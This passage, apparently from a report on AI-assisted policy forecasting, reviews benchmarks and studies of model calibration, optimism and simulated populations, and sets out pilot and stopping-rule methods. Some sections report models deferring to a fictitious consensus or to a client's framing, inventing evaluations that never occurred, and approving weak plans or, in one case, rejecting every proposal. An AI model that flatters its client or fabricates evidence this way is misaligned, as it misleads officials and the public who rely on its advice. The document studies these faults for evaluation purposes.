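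The gap alone doesn't prove that the models are ideologically biased. About 58 percent of the 878 results matched the intervention view. A forecaster with no ideology who knew only this base rate, and picked the intervention side at random 58 percent of the time, would correctly predict 58 percent of the intervention results and 42 percent of the market ones, a gap of 16 points. The models' predictions favoured the intervention side 59.5 percent of the time, hardly more often than the published results did. Lee and colleagues also caution that ideology may not be the whole explanation.

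Whatever its cause, the pattern affects which warnings an official receives. In economics, models seem more likely to miss harms that free-market critics would have predicted, though they might have learned from texts about reform to expect backfires too often. A tester can check for the pattern by reporting missed harms and false alarms separately for programmes that expand government's role and those that reduce it.

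### Writing stories about side effects

All of these questions specify which outcome the model should consider. Some researchers instead have models list possible side effects, to find ones that nobody has thought to ask about.

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write short stories about harms from generative AI in the news media, then rewrite each one as if a transparency rule in the European Union's AI Act were in force. They asked 234 people to rate the stories for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and the effect on vulnerable groups. The raters thought the rule would reduce harms to work and well-being but do little about harms to social cohesion and security.

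A daycare manager could use the same method before introducing a fine. One story might follow a parent who leaves work early to avoid the fine, and another a parent who happily pays it to finish a meeting. The second story describes the backfire, which may be easier to notice when following one person through an afternoon. But readers' ratings only measure how believable they find each story, and many people would probably have found the first more plausible, which is why the Haifa result was surprising.

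Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, replaced most of the human raters with a model to compare many more combinations of policies. They adjusted the model's instructions until its ratings resembled people's. On stories kept aside for testing, its ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. Individual readers in the earlier study had hardly agreed with one another, so the model was matching an average opinion that few of them may have held.

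Barnett and colleagues say that their ratings measure perceived reductions in harm, not actual ones. Their method also defines the rewritten story as one in which the policy has reduced the harm to some degree. This leaves little room for a story in which the policy makes things worse, so the method is better suited to comparing promising measures than to finding ones that backfire.

### Simulated populations

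Simulated survey respondents usually answer one at a time. In a simulated population, many artificial people respond to a policy, and in some versions also to one another. These simulations could reveal second-order effects, such as parents arriving later because they see others arrive late. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists recent examples, including a simulation of a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 artificial people.

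How useful such a simulation is to an official depends on what its builders compared it with. *PolicySim* (2026) describes a simulated social media platform that reproduced patterns in human users' behaviour 8.26 percent more accurately than simpler alternatives. When its builders switched on a recommendation algorithm, the artificial users became more polarised. This side effect is plausible, but accurately reproducing individual users' behaviour does not confirm that it would occur on a real platform.

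Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, had a small Gemini model predict how ten artificial residents of the United Arab Emirates would respond to Covid-19 restrictions. They fitted the results to a year of data on people's movements, then compared the simulation with real changes in behaviour on ten later dates, in six kinds of place. The table compares its errors with those of a conventional statistical program.

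| Place | Conventional program | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and leisure | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |

The simulation's average error was 20.7 percent lower than the conventional program's, but this advantage came entirely from workplaces, where the conventional program did extremely badly. Across the other five categories, the simulation's average error was about 18 percent higher. The test doesn't show how well the simulation predicts the effect of changing a policy, because people's movements also depended on the season, the spread of the virus and much else.

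Koaik and colleagues tested policy changes by varying the strictness of restrictions in a simulation of one day in April 2020. Under the actual rules, which scored 90 on a strictness scale of 0 to 100, 93 percent of simulated people stayed at home. The share was 73 percent with strictness at 60, and 95 percent at 100. The researchers considered these results plausible because stricter rules led to more compliance. A correct simulation of the Haifa daycare centres would have failed that check, because the penalty there reduced compliance. Checking results against common sense can catch programming errors, but it can also lead researchers to discard the surprising predictions that an official most needs.

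In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to choose among homelessness policies for four cities, and compared the choices with those of local experts in three of the cities. Agreement with experts shows that a model shares their judgement, but the experts could be wrong about what a policy would do.

They also ran policies through a simulation of homeless people in Barcelona. A language model translated each policy into changes in the rules that govern how the simulated people behave, and the simulation then calculated how well their needs were met. The model's predictions about how people will respond are therefore built into the simulation. If the rules have everyone accept an offered shelter place, the simulation can't show that some people would rather stay on the street.

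Simulated people may also be too alike. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites earlier research in which simulated survey answers matched broad averages but varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt. Too little variation could hide a backfire concentrated in one group, as in the second daycare trial, where lateness rose most among families that were already often late.

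*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that governments should not base important decisions on simulated populations without clear limits on how people build, test and use them. One of its conditions is that the people being simulated take part. This could make the simulation better as well as fairer, since a few Haifa parents could have told a simulation's builders what they feared would happen if they were often late.

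### From a plausible list to a confirmed prediction

Stories and simulations can suggest effects that nobody had considered, but a suggestion counts as a successful prediction only if someone records it before the results are known and a later measurement confirms it. The scenario studies and the homelessness project did not test their suggestions this way. The pandemic simulation study compared forecasts with later data, but only for movements that the simulation's builders had chosen in advance, not for side effects that the model had generated.

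A company with 40 daycare centres could run such a test when it introduces late fees. It would ask an adviser for ten likely effects, with or without using stories or a simulation, and store the list where nobody could change it. It would then introduce the fee at 20 randomly chosen centres and compare them with the others after three months. Suppose the adviser predicted that parents who were often late would become even later and that more teachers would resign. If frequent latecomers became later only at the centres with fees, while resignations were the same in both groups, the adviser would have one confirmed prediction and one false alarm. To check these predictions, the company would have to start recording each family's pickup times and each centre's resignations before the fees began.

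## Overconfidence in AI advice about policy

Most officials have to decide how far to trust an AI adviser before any results come in, unlike a daycare company, which can check a prediction about late fees within three months. Officials may trust the adviser too much if its forecasts are more certain, or more favourable, than the evidence justifies. At least four faults can produce such forecasts, and an adviser can have one without the others. The table illustrates them with a mentoring scheme for teenagers.

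| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that are too extreme | The adviser puts the risk of backfire at 1 percent when it is really 5 percent | Compare many stated probabilities with how often the events happened |
| A tilt towards good outcomes | It predicts large benefits from schemes that achieve small ones | Check whether results are worse than forecast more often than they are better |
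| Agreement with the client | Its forecast improves when the mayor mentions that she likes the scheme | Ask the same question with different opinions attached |
| Answering without knowledge | It describes an evaluation that never took place | Ask factual questions, including some about invented studies, and let it decline |

### Probabilities that are too extreme

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked models 1,000 numerical questions about the real world and had them give ranges that should contain the answer 90 percent of the time. No model's ranges contained the answer that often, and they missed more often when the quantities were larger. The best evidence against overconfidence is Vivalt's test, in which five of six models gave 80 percent ranges that contained about 80 percent of the treatment effects.

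Vivalt's prompt may explain part of the difference. She told the models to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and chance variation in the trial, which should produce wider ranges. An official who simply asks for "a forecast" may therefore get narrower ranges than Vivalt did. Another possible reason is that treatment effects measured in standard deviations mostly fall close to zero, while the quantities in the other benchmark vary greatly in size.

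An adviser can also be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about rare harms. Suppose an adviser gives 1,000 probabilities. 900 concern ordinary matters, such as whether enough teenagers will enrol, and are perfectly calibrated. In the other 100, the adviser gives a programme a 1 percent chance of backfiring, and five of the programmes backfire. The stated risk is 4 percentage points too low in a tenth of the forecasts, so the average calibration error across all 1,000 is only 0.4 points. A tester would call this adviser well calibrated, even though programmes backfire five times as often as it predicts.

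A small test could easily miss overconfidence. If 36 programmes, the number of papers in Vivalt's sample, each had a 5 percent risk of backfiring, the chance of seeing at most one backfire would be 46 percent. That result would also be unsurprising if the true risk were 1 percent. A tester has to check the low-probability forecasts of harm separately, and needs hundreds of them.

### A tilt towards good outcomes

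In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tried to measure models' optimism without waiting for results. They wrote 60 short scenarios, ten of them about public policies such as congestion pricing and a longer school day. They asked 16 models, all since superseded, for the chance that each venture would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100 percent. A model's score is how far their sum exceeds 100, so a 60 percent chance of success and a 50 percent chance of failure give a score of +10.

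Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism, and 14 of the 16 models scored positive, from +4.2 to +16.6. The exceptions were Anthropic's larger models, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

But the score treats success and failure alike, so it doesn't measure optimism. A model that gives a 50 percent chance of success and a 60 percent chance of failure also scores +10. A model that gives every venture a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of failure scores zero, even if most of the ventures fail. The average answers of six models in a smaller set of runs show this problem.

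| Model | Chance of success | Chance of failure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated failure as more likely than success. The scenarios are fictional and have no outcomes, so no one can tell whether any of the six models was too hopeful.

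The benchmark shows that a model's forecast depends on which outcome the question names. GPT-5.4 scored +11.0 on the policy scenarios, so an official who asked it whether a scheme would succeed would get a forecast 11 points more favourable than a colleague who asked whether it would fail. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored −11.6, the question about success would get the less favourable forecast. Officials probably ask more often whether a plan will work, so GPT-5.4's inconsistency could have much the same effect as optimism. Asking both questions and averaging the two implied chances of success removes the inconsistency, but it would not correct an underlying bias towards optimism or pessimism.

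Developers' training choices seem to influence the score. Cho and Koshiyama compared raw text predictors with the chat assistants built from them. The score rose by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs of Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs of Qwen models. Users have less control. Warning GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic lowered its average estimate by only 3.6 points. Stating a base rate in the scenario removed the inconsistency, but only because the models repeated that rate.

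Showing that AI predictions tilt one way requires comparing them with real outcomes. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had OpenAI's o3-mini tone down ten opinion headlines and their teasers from MSNBC, a liberal American news outlet. The model replaced charged words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". The changes made no significant difference to how biased, trustworthy or complete 176 conservative readers found the headlines, or to how open they were to the argument. Six models that simulated the same readers all predicted an improvement on all four measures.

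In a second experiment, o3-mini rewrote the headlines more thoroughly, and conservative readers' ratings did improve. All six models still overestimated the fall in perceived bias, predicting 0.30 to 0.58 points on a seven-point scale when the actual fall across conservative and liberal readers was 0.16. Three models were too pessimistic about liberal readers and wrongly predicted that the new headlines would backfire among them.

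Feroz and Kunst describe this as models overestimating their own effectiveness. But o3-mini wrote all the edits, so the other five models exaggerated the effects of edits they had not written. The result is most relevant to a city that has a model reword a letter to parents and then tests the new wording on simulated parents. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of whole programmes, because the experiments measured only immediate ratings of headlines.

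In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a task more like reviewing a plan. They took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked the models whether each proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. The conference's reviewers had rated 641 of the proposals as sound and 458 as weak. On average, the models approved 92 percent of the sound proposals, but also 74 percent of the weak ones.

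A model's approval is therefore little evidence that a proposal is good. A model with these average rates would approve about 927 proposals, and 37 percent of those would be weak, compared with 42 percent of the whole set. Its rejections would be more informative, because 69 percent of the rejected proposals would be weak.

The reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have noticed weaknesses that were not apparent from the proposals alone. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing any results. The models still approved 65 percent of the proposals these researchers considered unsound.

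A stricter prompt did not solve the problem. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, approval rates fell to 20 percent for weak proposals and 36 percent for sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 best distinguished the two groups, approving 66 percent of the sound proposals and 28 percent of the weak ones. Models can detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals to include experiments that did not fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent.

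Judging whether a machine-learning experiment is well designed is different from predicting whether a social programme will work. The Cambridge-Somerville study was a well-designed experiment, but the programme it tested still seems to have done harm. The benchmark is more relevant when an official asks an adviser to check an evaluation plan, or the reasoning behind a programme, for flaws. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that the official should take an objection seriously but give little weight to approval.

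Models may lean towards approving interventions because they learn from a literature that leaves out failures. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison in psychology in which 96 percent of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44 percent of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. A model trained mostly on ordinary papers might expect most interventions to work, which would fit the finding in *EconCausal* that models rarely predict null results. Lee offers no data on models but proposes having them predict the outcomes of several hundred completed clinical trials. This test could be misleading if the models had already seen the outcomes in training.

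### Agreement with the client

In one of five prompts, Yanjie He told models that analysts agreed the policy in question had made no difference. The consensus was fictitious, and it was wrong for all 26 of the harder questions. On the eight about counter-intuitive findings, accuracy fell from 70 percent with a plain prompt to 41.6 percent. On the other 18, about unsurprising findings, it fell further, from about 73 to 31 percent, which is slightly worse than choosing at random among the three possible answers.

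The models dropped well-established results because of one unsupported sentence. This is worrying, even though deferring to analysts is often sensible and a real consensus would be evidence. A minister's briefing could easily contain such a sentence, although the experiment did not test whether a client's own opinion has the same effect.

Cho and Koshiyama argue that a tendency to please the user does not explain their results, because the two models they checked gave nearly the same estimates whether a scenario was about a stranger, "you" or a close friend. But none of these versions mentioned anyone's hopes or beliefs. Changing the facts had a much larger effect, with one encouraging sentence raising the estimates by 13 to 15 points and one discouraging sentence lowering them by 7 to 10. Some of this is reasonable, since a founder's experience is relevant to a company's prospects. But whoever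 writes the briefing can therefore shift the forecast without stating an opinion.

A tester can directly measure how much a minister's opinion sways an adviser's forecasts by giving the adviser the same plan in three separate sessions. The tester gives no opinion in the first session, says in the second that the minister is convinced the plan will work, and says in the third that she fears it will do harm. The forecasts should be the same, apart from the small variation between repeated runs.

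Telling a model to answer as an expert can make it less accurate. When the prompt described the model as an experienced econometrician, accuracy on the 26 harder questions fell from 72 to 53 percent. In about two-thirds of the errors, the model answered "no significant change", which Yanjie He attributes to excessive hedging. That answer would often be right for real programmes, so the same tendency might do less damage outside the benchmark.

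### Answering without knowledge

The AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) runs a factual quiz called AA-Omniscience, in which models lose marks for wrong answers but can decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. In October and November, the firm reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

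A low hallucination rate indicates that a model tends to decline questions it can't answer correctly, not that it knows a lot. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest rate on one of Artificial Analysis's lists, at 1 percent, and a model that declined every question would score zero. The share of a model's answers that are wrong is a different measure, and it matters more to an official. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, 20 wrongly and declines the rest, its hallucination rate is 50 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't answer correctly, but only a quarter of its 80 answers are wrong.

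A model can guess at facts without being overconfident in its forecasts. GPT-6 Astra guessed wrongly on about half of the quiz questions it could not answer, but its ranges for treatment effects were close to calibrated in Vivalt's test. The greater risk is that an adviser will cite invented evidence. If it can't recall a trial of a similar mentoring scheme, it may describe one that never took place. A tester could check for this by asking about ten real evaluations and ten invented ones, and counting how many of the invented ones the adviser describes as real.

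### Why people trust weak forecasts

A fluent explanation can make a forecast seem better founded than it is. In one of Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, a student has attended most classes but finds some exam topics unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72 percent chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 20 percent chance of failing. It supported both figures with the same facts. A reader who saw only one of the explanations would be satisfied with it and could not tell from it that the two chances add up to only 92 percent.

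An AI's forecasting record can look better than it is. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026) found that when ChatGPT was told to forecast American inflation from a date in the past, its forecasts were about as good as those of standard methods. Its forecasts collected in real time were mostly inaccurate and out of date. An official who had seen only the first result would have trusted the forecasts too much.

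Asking a confident expert to check the forecast may not help, since DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident human forecasters were less accurate. A department could test how much explanations influence its own staff by giving half of them forecasts alone and the other half the same forecasts with explanations. If the explanations raise confidence in the wrong forecasts as much as in the right ones, they persuade staff without helping them judge accuracy.

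People may also mistake a long list of risks for a complete one. Suppose an adviser names ten possible harms from a mentoring scheme, and the city prepares for all ten. The list's length doesn't show how many harms are missing, but a second adviser's list can help estimate the number roughly. If the second list also has ten harms and six of them are on the first, the first adviser found 60 percent of what the second found. If it found 60 percent of all the harms that such advisers could name, there are about 17 in total. The two lists together contain 14, so about three are missing from both.

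Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. It assumes the two lists are independent, but two language models are likely to list the same harms and miss the same ones, so the true number of missing harms is probably higher than the estimate. The estimate also leaves out any harm that neither model could have listed.

### The same error in many places

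Asking a model the same question again rarely exposes a mistake, so an official who gets the same answer ten times learns little more than from the first answer. In Yanjie He's benchmark, taking the most common answer from ten runs raised accuracy on the harder counter-intuitive questions only from 69 to 71.9 percent. When Vivalt asked for the same forecasts again, the new ones had an average correlation of 0.97 with the old ones.

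Asking a different model may not help much, because models' errors tend to be similar, as in Spiro's forecasting data. Nine of the 12 models Ho and colleagues tested approved more than 70 percent of the weak proposals, and those nine came from six developers. All six models in the news study predicted that the rewritten headlines would most affect people who identified strongly with their political side. Among real readers, strength of identification made no difference, and the headlines most affected people with little trust in the media. However, all six models came from OpenAI, so other developers' models may not make this error.

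Shared errors become more serious when many agencies rely on the same model. Suppose 50 cities are considering the same harmful programme, each will adopt it unless warned, and any adviser has a 20 percent chance of failing to warn them. If the cities use advisers whose errors are independent, about ten cities will adopt the programme, and there is practically no chance that all 50 will. If they all use one adviser and get the same answer, there is an 80 percent chance that no city adopts the programme and a 20 percent chance that all 50 do.

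The average number of adopters is ten in both cases, but the harm is harder to discover in the second. Researchers can compare ten adopters with the other 40 cities, but if all 50 adopt the programme, a rise in arrests may look like a national trend. Real cases would fall in between, because officials ask different questions and don't always follow the advice. One advantage of a shared adviser is that correcting an error in the model would improve the advice to all 50 cities at once.

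## Using an AI forecast when deciding on a programme

Even an overconfident AI adviser can improve a decision if the official asks it the right questions in the right order and checks its answers against other evidence. In 2025 and 2026, governments used AI in policy work mainly to find evidence, draft documents and test wording.

The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews the government's assessments of what new regulations will cost and achieve, found AI good at searching hundreds of the committee's past opinions and drafting routine text. Useful criticism was harder to get, because a strict prompt produced objections to everything and a lenient one missed real gaps. The model could check whether an assessment followed the Treasury's official method, but not whether its assumptions were defensible. The committee is considering letting departments get AI feedback on drafts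 before formal review, though it worries that they would learn to game the system.

In *Treasury*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Lucy Rigby (2026) reported that Treasury officials use Microsoft's Copilot and an internal tool, HMT-GPT, to help draft policy, but not legislation. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes a tool from the British charity Nesta that finds and summarises evidence. The tool's pilots included 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care.

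GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* (2026) describes the use of AI that comes closest to predicting unintended consequences. Echo uses AI personas to spot how citizens might misread a government message. The paper gives the example of a British stay-at-home poster from January 2021, which showed women cleaning and teaching children while a man relaxed on a sofa. The public saw a message about gender roles.

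### A procedure

An official who wants a forecast of a programme's effects could take these steps.

1. Look up how often similar programmes have done harm, before asking the model anything. This gives a starting estimate that the model can't influence. Leaving this step to the model may not help, because when Vivalt told models to start from comparable studies, their accuracy did not consistently improve.
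2. Decide which forecasts would change the plan. Otherwise even an accurate forecast may have no effect. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a large pilot in which some caseworkers received software that recommended the best employment programme for each job seeker. They largely ignored it.
3. Ask for routes to harm before showing the model the case in favour. Models tend to go along with opinions in a briefing, so the first description should contain only facts about the programme.
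4. Ask for probabilities of harm, benefit and no clear difference on named outcomes, because nobody can score "there may be risks". Then ask what evidence would change those probabilities. If the answer is "an earlier trial that found harm", the official knows what to search for. The official should also check that any study the model cites exists.
5. Repeat the questions with altered wording and with other models. If the answers vary widely, the official should not rely on any one of them.
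6. Record the forecast before deciding, with the date, the model's version and the prompts. Aldana, Barak Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Social Systems*, recommend writing down assumptions in advance, partly because this reduces the risk of confirmation bias. The record should also include any changes to the programme, or a warning that led to a successful redesign will later look like a false alarm.
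7. Choose between launch, redesign, pilot and refusal. Launching makes sense when the risk is low and the programme is easy to reverse. Redesign is better if there is a specific danger that is cheap to remove, such as unsupervised time, but the new version needs a new forecast. A pilot is worthwhile when its result could change the decision. If there is already good evidence of harm, the official should refuse.

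Consulting several models is more useful for finding disagreement than for confirming an answer. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models from different companies to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. For Spain, Claude Sonnet 4 gave pensions 26 percent and GPT-4o gave them 8 percent, a difference any official would notice. But European countries spend about 40 to 45 percent of their social budgets on pensions, and none of the four models came close. The models were proposing budgets, not predicting them, so a low figure is not strictly an error, but comparing the models with one another would not have shown how far they all were from current practice.

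### Dark logic models

A logic model is a diagram of how a programme is meant to work, from its staff and money through its activities to its results. *'Dark logic'* (Bonell, Jamal and colleagues, 2014) proposes drawing a second diagram, a "dark logic model", of how the same programme could cause harm.

One example is an English youth programme that offered education, sport and mentoring to teenagers aged 13 to 15, partly to prevent pregnancies. Girls in the programme had nearly four times as many pregnancies as girls in similar areas without it. The areas were not chosen at random and many teenagers dropped out of the study, but the evaluators concluded that the programme was probably harmful. They learned afterwards that some sites, under pressure to meet recruitment targets, had enrolled pupils whose schools sent them there instead of to lessons. This may have made them feel labelled as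 deviant. The evaluators had not planned to measure this, so they could not test the explanation.

Bonell and colleagues suggest three ways to find such routes in advance: working out how staff and participants will respond to the programme's rules and targets, comparing it with similar programmes that worked or did harm, and consulting people who know local conditions. An AI adviser can probably help most with the comparison, which requires wide reading. It can't replace talking to the site managers, who in this case were very anxious about their targets.

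Evaluators rarely plan to study how a programme might cause harm. Bonell and colleagues checked 43 plans for British public health studies. Fourteen did not mention harm, and only one aimed to examine how it might arise. A later exception is *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the plan for a trial of volunteer "alcohol health champions". Its researchers drew a dark logic model, which shows how a programme might cause harm, using five categories: direct injury, psychological harm, unequal benefits, harm to groups, and money diverted from something better. An official could ask an AI adviser for possible harms in each category. *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* uses a dark logic model to identify what researchers still need to find out about treating hospital patients at home.

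Here is a simple dark logic model for a prison-visit programme.

| Part of the programme | Intended effect | Possible route to harm | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inmates describe violence in prison | Teenagers fear prison | They take the talk as a dare or admire the inmates | What they say about the inmates a week later |
| Groups of 15 to 20 attend together | Visits stay cheap | Teenagers make friends with others who offend | Offences that visitors commit together |
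| Schools and courts choose who goes | Visits reach those at risk | Teachers and police start treating visitors as criminals | School exclusions and police stops |
| The visit lasts one day | The shock is enough | Adults think the problem is solved and withdraw other help | Hours of other support |

These routes to harm are only hypotheses, because the trials of Scared Straight and similar programmes did not measure how the harm arose. Petrosino and colleagues initially suspected that harsher talks did more damage, but one of the largest harmful effects came from the 1960s Michigan programme, whose report describes only tours. Softening the talks might therefore not remove the harm. Attitude surveys cannot replace measuring offending, because they were a reliable sign of harm in New Jersey, where visitors' attitudes towards crime were worse than the comparison group's, but not in California.

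### How large a pilot must be

Suppose a city wants to pilot a new kind of prison visit. Petrosino and colleagues argue that anyone proposing one must first show how it differs from the visits that did harm. If the city can show this, its pilot needs to be large enough to detect harm of the size found in earlier studies.

If 40 percent of teenagers reoffend without a visit, their odds of reoffending are 40/60, or 0.67. Petrosino and colleagues found that visits multiplied the odds by 1.6 to 1.7. At the midpoint, 1.65, the visitors' odds would be 1.1, so 1.1/2.1, or about 52 percent, would reoffend.

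A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the effect is real. For 80 percent power, the number of teenagers needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.524 × 0.476) / 0.124² ≈ 250

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance test and the 0.84 from choosing 80 percent power. The middle bracket measures chance variation in the two groups, and 0.124 is the difference between their reoffending rates. The pilot therefore needs about 500 teenagers, more than half of the 946 participants that Petrosino and colleagues count across all nine earlier trials.

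Smaller pilots could easily miss the harm. A pilot with 100 teenagers per group would have about a 42 percent chance of detecting it, and one with 30 per group, as in the 1960s Michigan trial, about a 16 percent chance. Detecting a smaller harm would also require a larger trial. If visits multiplied the odds by 1.3, the city would need about 930 teenagers per group.

### When a pilot is worth running

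An AI forecast can help the city decide whether to run the pilot. Suppose the full programme would reach 10,000 teenagers. For simplicity, assume it either works and 500 fewer reoffend, or backfires and 1,200 more do.

If the forecast gives a 20 percent chance of backfire, launching immediately would prevent an average of 160 teenagers from reoffending (0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 1,200). A pilot with 250 teenagers per group would detect 80 percent of backfires. If the city ran this pilot first and launched unless it found significant harm, the average would rise to about 350.

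The city could instead launch the programme only if fewer visitors than non-visitors reoffended in the pilot. This stricter rule would almost never approve the harmful programme, but would reject the good one about 12 percent of the time. The table shows how many teenagers each choice would prevent from reoffending, on average, before counting the cost of the pilot. Refusing the programme counts as zero.

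| Forecast chance of backfire | Launch now | Pilot, then launch unless it finds significant harm | Pilot, then launch only if visitors do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 480 | 490 | 430 |
| 4% | 430 | 470 | 420 |
| 20% | 160 | 350 | 350 |
| 50% | −350 | 130 | 220 |
| 80% | −860 | −90 | 90 |

Suppose the pilot's expense and delay are as bad as 100 teenagers reoffending. At 1 or 4 percent, the pilot adds too little to justify them, so the city should launch the programme and monitor the results. At 20 or 50 percent, it should run the pilot. At 80 percent, the pilot again adds too little, even under the stricter rule, so the city should reject the programme.

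The city should also require more evidence when the forecast risk is high, looking for signs of benefit and not just a lack of proven harm. When the risk is low, the main danger is rejecting a good programme because of an unlucky result.

Many programmes cost money but have no clear effect, which makes launching less attractive. The pilot could also do harm, because if the visits backfired, about 31 of its 250 visitors would reoffend who otherwise would not have. Finally, the forecast may be wrong, so the city should check whether it would choose differently if the true risk were half or double the stated risk.

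### Which trials to fund

Vivalt applies similar reasoning to research as a whole. She proposes concentrating research on questions where AI forecasts are uncertain, particularly where an answer could change a policy decision. Officials often have no trial to consult, so a forecast can be useful even if it only improves on their guesses.

A wide forecast range doesn't always mean a question is important to study. Vivalt's ranges cover the result a trial will report, which depends partly on chance. A range may therefore be wide simply because the planned trial is small. A funder should ask for the range of the true effect instead.

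Funders also have reason to test some programmes for which the models give confident forecasts. If they stopped testing those programmes, nobody would discover the models' confident mistakes, which different models may share. There would also be fewer new results for checking forecasts and training later models. A funder could reserve one trial in five for programmes chosen at random from those with confident forecasts. It would spend some money on confirming predictable results, but would learn how often the confidence was justified.

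### Monitoring and stopping

*How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes what can happen without a pilot or early warning signs. In 2014 the UK Ministry of Justice launched Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform that hired 21 private companies to supervise low- and medium-risk offenders. The ministry paid them partly by results, but data on reoffending took two years to arrive. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22 percent. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

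Gilbert considers the failure predictable, though that is easier to say afterwards. Without a pilot, it is hard to know how much of the 22 percent rise the reform caused. Monitoring only the share of people who reoffended would have made the reform look like a modest success, so officials should track both how many people reoffend and how often. They should also track signs of trouble that appear sooner, such as missed appointments. Contracts should state what it will cost to stop the programme.

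When a programme will eventually reach everyone, officials can start it in different areas at different times, in random order. The trial of alcohol health champions uses this approach, called a stepped-wedge design. Areas still waiting for the programme provide a comparison, so officials are less likely to mistake a harmful effect for a national trend.

A stopping rule should specify the outcome, the date of each check and the result that will halt the programme. For the prison-visit pilot, the city might check after the first 100 teenagers in each group have completed six months, and stop if the visitors' reoffending rate is at least 15 percentage points higher than the other group's. This rule would stop the pilot about 1.5 percent of the time if the visits made no difference, but only about 35 percent of the time if they did the harm assumed above, so the city would still need the full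 results.

Checking more often without adjusting the significance threshold increases false alarms. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5 percent threshold, a programme with no effect has about a 14 percent chance of showing a significant difference at least once. Using a threshold of about 1.6 percent at each check brings that chance back to 5 percent. Someone outside the programme should have the power to stop it, because its managers might otherwise end the evaluation and keep the programme, as happened in California.

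### The cost of false warnings

Because most programmes don't backfire, even a useful adviser will raise many false alarms. In the example above, if officials block the programme when it would have worked, 500 more teenagers reoffend. Nobody would notice, because no one observes what a cancelled programme would have achieved. But an official who launches a harmful programme may face an inquiry, so officials have a reason to be too cautious.

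An official who believed the critics of vaccination payments would have given up a rise in uptake to avoid harms that the Swedish studies did not find.

False alarms can also make people ignore real ones. Liu and colleagues cite a widely used hospital system that raised alerts for 18 percent of patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Officials could similarly learn to ignore warnings from an adviser that objects to every plan.

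A department can estimate how often its adviser's warnings are false alarms by piloting a random sample of the programmes the adviser warned against, excluding any with strong evidence of harm. If most of the piloted programmes turn out to be harmless, the department should require a higher forecast risk before blocking a programme.

### Who answers for a missed harm

The person who approves a programme should answer for the decision, whatever the adviser predicted. Turobov and Coyle, Cambridge researchers who compared four ways of analysing United Nations texts, call even the choice of how to analyse policy documents with a model a governance decision, because it shapes the evidence a government acts on. The UK Cabinet Office also treats evaluation as a way to hold people accountable for spending. But this works only if someone can still identify who decided what. Gilbert complains that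 some policies take so long to show results that everyone responsible has moved on.

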